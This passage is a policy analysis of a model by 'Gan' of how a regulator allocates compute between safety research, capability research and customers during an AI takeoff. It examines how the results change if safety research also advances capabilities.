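Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the shares, and, in the main formulas, that safety research has no effect on capabilities. Suppose instead that each unit of safety compute advanced capabilities 30% as much as a unit of capability research. Under Gan's equations, raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% by taking compute from customers would then end the takeoff period about nine days early instead of leaving it unchanged. Taking the same compute from capability research would delay the end by about 0.8 months instead of 1.2. In both cases, safety research would have less time than the regulator intended, although customers would get better models sooner.

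This matters most for a regulator who must set fixed shares in advance. Gan finds that the regulator loses little by committing to such a rule before knowing how well safety research works, as long as safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the size of that side effect changes how much service customers lose under each rule, and so which rules the regulator can accept. The regulator would therefore do well to measure how much safety research is dual-use before fixing a minimum share for it.
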